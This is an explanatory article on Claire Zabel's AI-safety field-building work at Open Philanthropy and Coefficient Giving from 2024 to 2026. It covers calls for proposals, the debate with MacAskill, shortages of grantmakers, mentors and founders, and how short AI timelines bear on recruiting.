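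Nobody had good evidence about which message worked better. David Moss of the research group Rethink Priorities told Barnes that he knew of no study that had tested this directly. In April 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research*, Open Philanthropy recommended $88,240 for Rethink Priorities to test how the public responds to different branding for effective altruism and longtermism. Such experiments can show which words people like, but they are much less informative about who will change careers, which was the question behind Zabel's memo.

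### The 2024 calls for proposals

Zabel had left the team by August 2024, when it replaced its 2021 call for outreach projects with two new calls. Rose and Bergal signed on the team's behalf.

In one call, which was entirely about AI, Open Philanthropy offered to fund training, events, groups and media that would bring people into work on risks from transformative AI or support those already doing it. The 2021 call had concentrated on gifted people aged 15 to 25, but now the team named fields it wanted to build up, including information security, AI policy and the economics of AI, and invited people from outside computer science. Its hypothetical examples included a retreat for law students, a conference for economists, a course for software engineers moving into security, and a weekly London meeting for mid-career professionals. The team was especially interested in events that connected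 experienced people with newcomers, which is close to what Nash had recommended.

The other call, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk*, covered several topics, including effective altruism, biosecurity, forecasting and the use of AI to improve reasoning. So the team still supported effective altruism, but someone who wanted to work on AI could now find funding without coming across it.

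### The reply to MacAskill

By 2025 some people thought the change had gone too far. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) wrote that AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruist groups at universities. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a human expert.) He wanted effective altruism to work on all the problems raised by the transition to AGI, including the welfare of AI systems, the character that developers give them, their power to persuade, and the danger that a small group will use them to seize control.

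MacAskill's argument was partly about a talent bottleneck. AI safety had fellowships and, at some companies, starting pay of around $1 million a year including shares, while hardly anyone was training people for these other problems. He also thought student groups had a particular reason to cover these problems. A typical member is about 20 and needs about three years to start contributing to AI safety, so one recruited in 2025 would start in 2028 at the earliest. That may be too late to help with alignment if AGI comes soon, but many of the other questions will remain open for longer.

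In a footnote, he quoted Zabel's memo. He conceded that it might have been good advice at the time, but thought that FTX and the surge of interest in AI had since shifted the balance too far from effective altruism toward AI risk.

Zabel replied the same day, speaking only for herself. She welcomed his pushback and agreed that the pendulum had "swung too far" and that effective altruist thinking had a "huge and very important role" in research on the transition. She thought effective altruists were among the people most likely to study these neglected questions rigorously, and that their values were likely to lead to compassionate and open-minded proposals.

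She did not say the memo had been wrong in 2022. A temporary, medium-sized shift leaves room for a later correction, and she had always wanted to keep the effective altruist route strong. She also did not say how much recruiting should move back, or endorse MacAskill's view that people entering the neglected areas would generally be worth more than additional AI safety researchers. She qualified his remark that most of the movement's leading thinkers seemed to have "abandoned" it. She thought most of them still held its values and worked on problems such as AI risk for its reasons, but no longer believed that achieving its goals involved much focus on effective altruism itself.

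In 2022, Zabel thought recruiters were missing capable people who would work on AI risk but were not drawn to effective altruism's philosophy. In 2025, she was instead asking for people who would apply effective altruist habits of thought to problems that did not yet have an established field.

Such people may be hard to spare. Under MacAskill's post, a commenter called cb pointed out that the new areas have even fewer mentors than AI safety, and that anyone wise enough to do well in them would also be valuable in AI safety. Raymond D, a commenter who works on some of these topics, doubted that effective altruists were the right people to add in large numbers. He would not want to double the number of researchers if all the newcomers leaned towards judging actions by their consequences, because they might share the same blind spots. Money was not the immediate obstacle, at least at Open Philanthropy;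 Rose wrote that his team there was open to funding recruitment and training in more of MacAskill's areas than it received applications for.

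## 2023 to 2026: the shortage of grantmakers, founders and generalists

In September 2023, while Zabel still ran the capacity-building team, Open Philanthropy opened applications for more than 20 positions on its catastrophic-risk teams. The following month, Ajeya Cotra wrote that the grantmaking teams, including Zabel's, were all "heavily capacity constrained". Cotra thought her technical safety team was the worst off. It had recommended about $25 million in grants the year before, and she expected more staff could easily double that.

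By then the funding surplus had gone. When it announced the round, Open Philanthropy said there were more opportunities than a year earlier but less total money in the field. A funder can be short of both money and grantmakers, because careful grantmaking is worth more when money is tight. Suppose a $200,000 grant looks about as good as the funder's last dollar, but a grantmaker discovers that it would achieve almost nothing. Cancelling it is worth as much as a new $200,000 donation. Staff believed they were probably misallocating tens of millions of dollars in ways that more hours of work could correct. Unlike Zabel's 2022 case for spending money to save time, this argument didn't depend on a surplus.

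Zabel's team advertised five kinds of job. Open Philanthropy, in an unsigned description of the team's work, counted the small number of people with the motivation, background knowledge and skills to contribute among the most important constraints. The team had no time to give university groups much besides money. It also wanted to turn some of its programmes into independent organisations, so it needed founders for work it was already doing, and a new chief of staff under Zabel would headhunt them.

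There were few suitable candidates. Zabel did not take part in the public question session that Cotra and colleagues held about the round, but her colleague Eli Rose did. Rose said that in the rounds he had seen, the team would often have hired nobody without the top one to three candidates. He guessed, without much confidence, that the hiring bar had been somewhat too high, which fits Zabel's regret in 2022 about excessive caution. He also thought that Open Philanthropy could not match what AI companies paid technical people. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the funder's AI governance team, added that it was hard to find technical people who would rather fund research than do it.

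### The Short Timelines team

Coefficient Giving's *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*, a hiring notice from November 2025, describes Zabel's current team as new. The team prepares for the possibility that transformative AI arrives before most of the people who will have to deal with it understand how fast the technology is moving. The notice advertised for a chief of staff to work with Zabel. One sample task was to get comments on a project proposal from 15 leading experts on AI strategy and revise it accordingly. Moritz von Knebel joined in May 2026 and holds that post (Coefficient Giving, *Moritz von Knebel*). Daniel, who evaluated the Wytham Abbey grant, is a senior program officer on the team.

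In spring 2026 the funder advertised more than ten further posts across five teams, including Zabel's, in Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. It described the Short Timelines team's mission as making sure that if money can improve outcomes in a world of short timelines, it does. Grants are only one of its tools. New staff could expect some mix of the following:

- writing proposals for organisations that ought to exist, finding and developing founders for them, and helping them start
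- research on strategy, in the form of memos that change what funders and others decide to do
- running grant programmes on topics where the team has its own view of what deserves money
- headhunting for important jobs, including jobs at organisations that don't exist yet
- bringing together small groups of senior people who work on neighbouring problems
- working with companies, or investing in them, where a charity is the wrong vehicle

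The team wanted people who would take on many kinds of projects, knew a lot about AI strategy and AI futurism, and liked starting things in poorly defined areas with few collaborators. None of the advertised grantmaking roles required the ability to replicate a technical paper.

These tasks suggest the team expects that many useful projects don't exist because nobody has come forward to lead them. It therefore needs founders, as well as staff who can decide what is missing and persuade somebody to build it, and it won't find either by waiting for applications. The notice is unsigned, so it is evidence of the team's needs more than of Zabel's opinions. The team's choice of projects does reflect her judgement, though. In her staff biography, Coefficient Giving describes the team as pursuing initiatives that "she thinks" will be especially helpful if transformative AI arrives soon.

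### "People, not funding"

In the same notice, Coefficient Giving said its biggest constraint was "people, not funding". The notice was an advertisement meant to attract applicants, and Zabel did not sign the statement. Coefficient Giving expected its catastrophic-risk teams to give about $1 billion in 2026, up from the $500 million or more it had expected for 2025. Each grantmaker was responsible for an average of more than $10 million a year.

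The $10 million figure is a loose minimum. In 2023 the funder was already telling applicants for Zabel's old team that they could expect to handle that much after their first year. Asya Bergal, who works on that team, said in 2026 that it had 11 staff and estimated that they were a third of the funder's AI grantmaking capacity, which implies about 33 people. If they handled the whole $1 billion, they would average about $30 million each. The notice includes biosecurity in the $1 billion, so the average for AI alone would be lower on that basis, but Muehlhauser expected about $1 billion for AI alone. Writing as lukeprog (2026), he predicted in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year.

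On 27 December 2025, Zabel (2025) wrote in *ClaireZabel's Quick takes* that there seemed to be "more funding gaps than there were a few years ago". She had given away well over 10% of her income that year, which she put down to these gaps. She thought the gaps existed partly because there were more good things to fund, and partly because large and small funders were passing over promising opportunities "for a variety of reasons", which she didn't specify. She didn't mention AI safety. She still expected the overwhelming majority of her own impact to come from her career, not her donations.

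A funder with plenty of money can still leave good projects unfunded if it has too few grantmakers. For example, if five grantmakers can each assess 20 proposals a year and 160 proposals worth funding arrive, 60 get no decision that year. Something like this has happened at Coefficient Giving, which closed an open call for proposals so that staff could spend more time creating new organisations. Muehlhauser said he would rather have had enough people to do both.

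The writer Scott Alexander was not convinced, and in a comment on Muehlhauser's post he named five organisations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. He also suggested that Coefficient Giving could copy the Survival and Flourishing Fund, if its approach works. The fund hires people temporarily, sometimes including Alexander, to look into applicants for a month or two, and then distributes millions of dollars.

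Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient Giving admires might still need money:

- The group may want other funders, whose money is scarcer.
- Its extra spending may do some good, but less than the funder's bar requires.
- It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and staff can't re-examine every grantee every few months.
- It may be waiting in a queue for a renewal or a larger grant.

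Only the last two reasons are about staff time. More grantmakers would shorten the queue, but they wouldn't help a group whose plans fall below the funding bar. Zabel's "variety of reasons" could cover all four, so her comment is compatible with a staff shortage but isn't evidence that she blames one.

### Whether the answer is more grantmakers

Muehlhauser's main reply to Alexander was that the new staff would mostly identify gaps, design organisations to fill them, find founders and help them get started. This work takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications. He acknowledged that founders are also scarce, but said that a grantmaker with time to search can find more of them, and that much of the team's success had come from people outside its usual circles.

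Other commenters doubted that grantmaking was the best use of capable people. Marcus Abramovitch estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and about 50 on funding it, which is 28 workers per grantmaker, or roughly three organisations of ten people each. He thought a grantmaker should be able to handle more. A Coefficient Giving employee, writing personally as cb, replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the number that mattered was how many people could be working on AI safety if somebody funded them. Abramovitch answered that having more money than good projects might equally be a reason for grantmakers to leave and run projects themselves.

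The disagreement is about whether a talented generalist achieves more by starting one organisation or by getting other people to start several. Buhl, a commenter who had done some work at an incubator, thought founding one thing yourself usually beats getting others to found a couple, because a vision is hard to pass on and the best people are already busy. A grantmaker who recruits three founders a year would achieve more than someone who founds one organisation, provided the recruits wouldn't have started something equally good anyway. Muehlhauser reported "strong success" but gave no figures. Aaron Scher, another commenter, said the key question was how well this approach works, and he had seen no evidence that settled it.

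The shortage also depends on the funder's standards, as it did in 2022. Muehlhauser wrote that the team often hires fewer people in a round than planned because too few candidates meet its standards. Coefficient Giving extended the 2026 deadline by a week because it had too few applications. An anonymous commenter later posted what appeared to be a rejection email from the same round, which put the total at more than 1,500 applications. If both accounts are accurate, the funder was short of applications it considered strong, and applicants could not have known this from the advertisement.

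### The other shortages

Zabel has not published a ranking of the kinds of people AI safety lacks. Her colleagues and others in the field have argued that it is short of several kinds besides grantmakers and founders.

Of the proposed bottlenecks, the shortage of experienced researchers who can supervise beginners has the broadest support. In the 2023 question session, Cotra called the lack of people who can mentor junior researchers the more severe constraint, though she wanted more strong researchers at every level. MATS Research heard much the same in its late-2025 interviews. Employers with no time to train beginners rely on recommendations from researchers they trust. AI tools are increasing the demand for experienced engineers, who notice badly designed generated code that beginners often accept. Interviewees expected less demand for junior technical work within two to five years.

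The interviews are a good record of employers' impressions, but they did not measure the shortage. MATS trains researchers for these employers and takes money from Coefficient Giving, so it has an interest in the subject. Some larger organisations told MATS that they could supervise more people but that internal limits on headcount had stopped them hiring. Zabel has said little about mentors in AI safety specifically. Her 2022 concern for experienced people's time applies to them, but it applies equally to fund managers and event organisers.

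There is less evidence on research managers. MATS Research reported growing demand for "amplifiers", who support research and run projects across organisations, but that category is wider than research management. In grantmaking, Muehlhauser said that his team can take on only so many early-career people before it needs more experienced managers, so a lack of managers explains part of the grantmaker shortage. Zabel's public writing does not compare research managers with other staff.

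The best evidence on generalists comes from Zabel's employer, Coefficient Giving. In the November 2025 notice, it described leadership capacity as an increasingly important constraint and said that hiring chiefs of staff had helped. In its forum announcement of the 2026 round, it said it wanted strong generalist judgement for most posts. This shows what one large funder needs, but a research laboratory might rank a generalist well below another senior scientist. Zabel discussed in 2022 how generalists should choose projects, and her team now recruits them, but she hasn't said publicly that they are the scarcest group.

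Policy work needs knowledge that is hard to get from reading. Interviewees told MATS Research that many technically strong candidates don't know how agencies and legislatures make decisions, and that people learn this mostly by working in government. This finding is weaker than those about technical research because MATS held fewer interviews about governance. Coefficient Giving's 2026 notice also suggests a need for specialised knowledge, with openings for a China specialist fluent in Mandarin, a campaign strategist and an expert in building political coalitions. Zabel has written about information security, a speciality the funder places partly under policy. Open Philanthropy's 2023 job page cited a 2019 piece on the subject by Zabel and Muehlhauser.

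In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal (2026) argued that many of the people large technical and policy organisations are now hiring would do more good by founding or joining organisations that recruit and train others. The main evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding, and a quarter named a university group.

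Like the 2020 survey, this one sampled mostly success stories. The funder was also measuring the results of its own grants. Bergal acknowledged having no rigorous way to compare capacity building with direct work. Even if the programmes recruit well, the field may not need more recruits while its existing beginners can't find supervisors. Bergal's proposal might worsen that shortage in the short run by drawing some capable people away from organisations that could train beginners. Zabel, who built Bergal's team, was unsure in 2022 whether the movement was already putting too much effort into recruitment, and she has not published an answer since.

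### Whether short timelines favour people who are ready now

If transformative AI may arrive within a few years, it seems to follow that the field should prefer people who can contribute immediately to those who need years of training. This is an inference from the work of Zabel's team, and Zabel has not stated it publicly. The arithmetic behind it is simple. Someone who trains for a period and then works until transformative AI arrives has the following number of useful years:

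| Training needed | AI arrives in 3 years | AI arrives in 15 years | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.5 | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 years | 1 | 13 | 7 |
| 5 years | 0 | 10 | 5 |

If transformative AI is three years away, a recruit who needs six months gives two and a half times as much work as one who needs two years. If it is 15 years away, the faster recruit gives only about a tenth more. A funder that thinks both dates are equally likely should prefer the faster recruit, who gives about a fifth more work on average. This assumes every year is equally valuable. If the last years before transformative AI matter most, the slower recruit's disadvantage is smaller, because that person will be working by then.

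How much the inference matters in practice depends on how long training takes. MacAskill had assumed about three years for a typical student. Bergal has seen many people, including some university students, do useful work less than a year after getting involved, and thinks short timelines count mainly against recruiting at secondary schools. Muehlhauser had hired four people during or soon after their studies, and within 18 months all of them had directed a lot of money and contributed to strategy. Jenna Parr, a commenter, pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford, so they may be a poor guide to how fast a typical graduate would learn.

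The argument may also differ between research and other work. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, who expected AI to surpass top human experts in 2028, would already put less effort into recruiting complete beginners because AI systems were becoming so good at research. Another replied that most of the value of people in AI safety doesn't come from their research, and that AI models can help newcomers make up for missing experience. MATS's interviewees, however, saw experienced engineers gain more from AI tools than inexperienced ones. Both views could be right if newcomers can use AI to learn a policy brief quickly but can't yet tell when its code is bad.

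Some preparation for an early arrival of AI is also useful if AI comes late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that research aimed at short timelines also builds a community that can turn to other problems later. It argues that detailed plans for using existing safety techniques are most valuable if time is short, while a strong AI safety field in China is more valuable if there is more time to build one.

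The inference therefore holds best for teenagers and for anyone entering a long apprenticeship. Zabel's 2021 call for proposals sought people from the age of 15, and short timelines weaken that part of her earlier approach most. They do much less to weaken the case for university students who learn fast. They strengthen the case for a security engineer or civil servant with 20 years' experience, provided that person can learn enough about AI risk in a few months.
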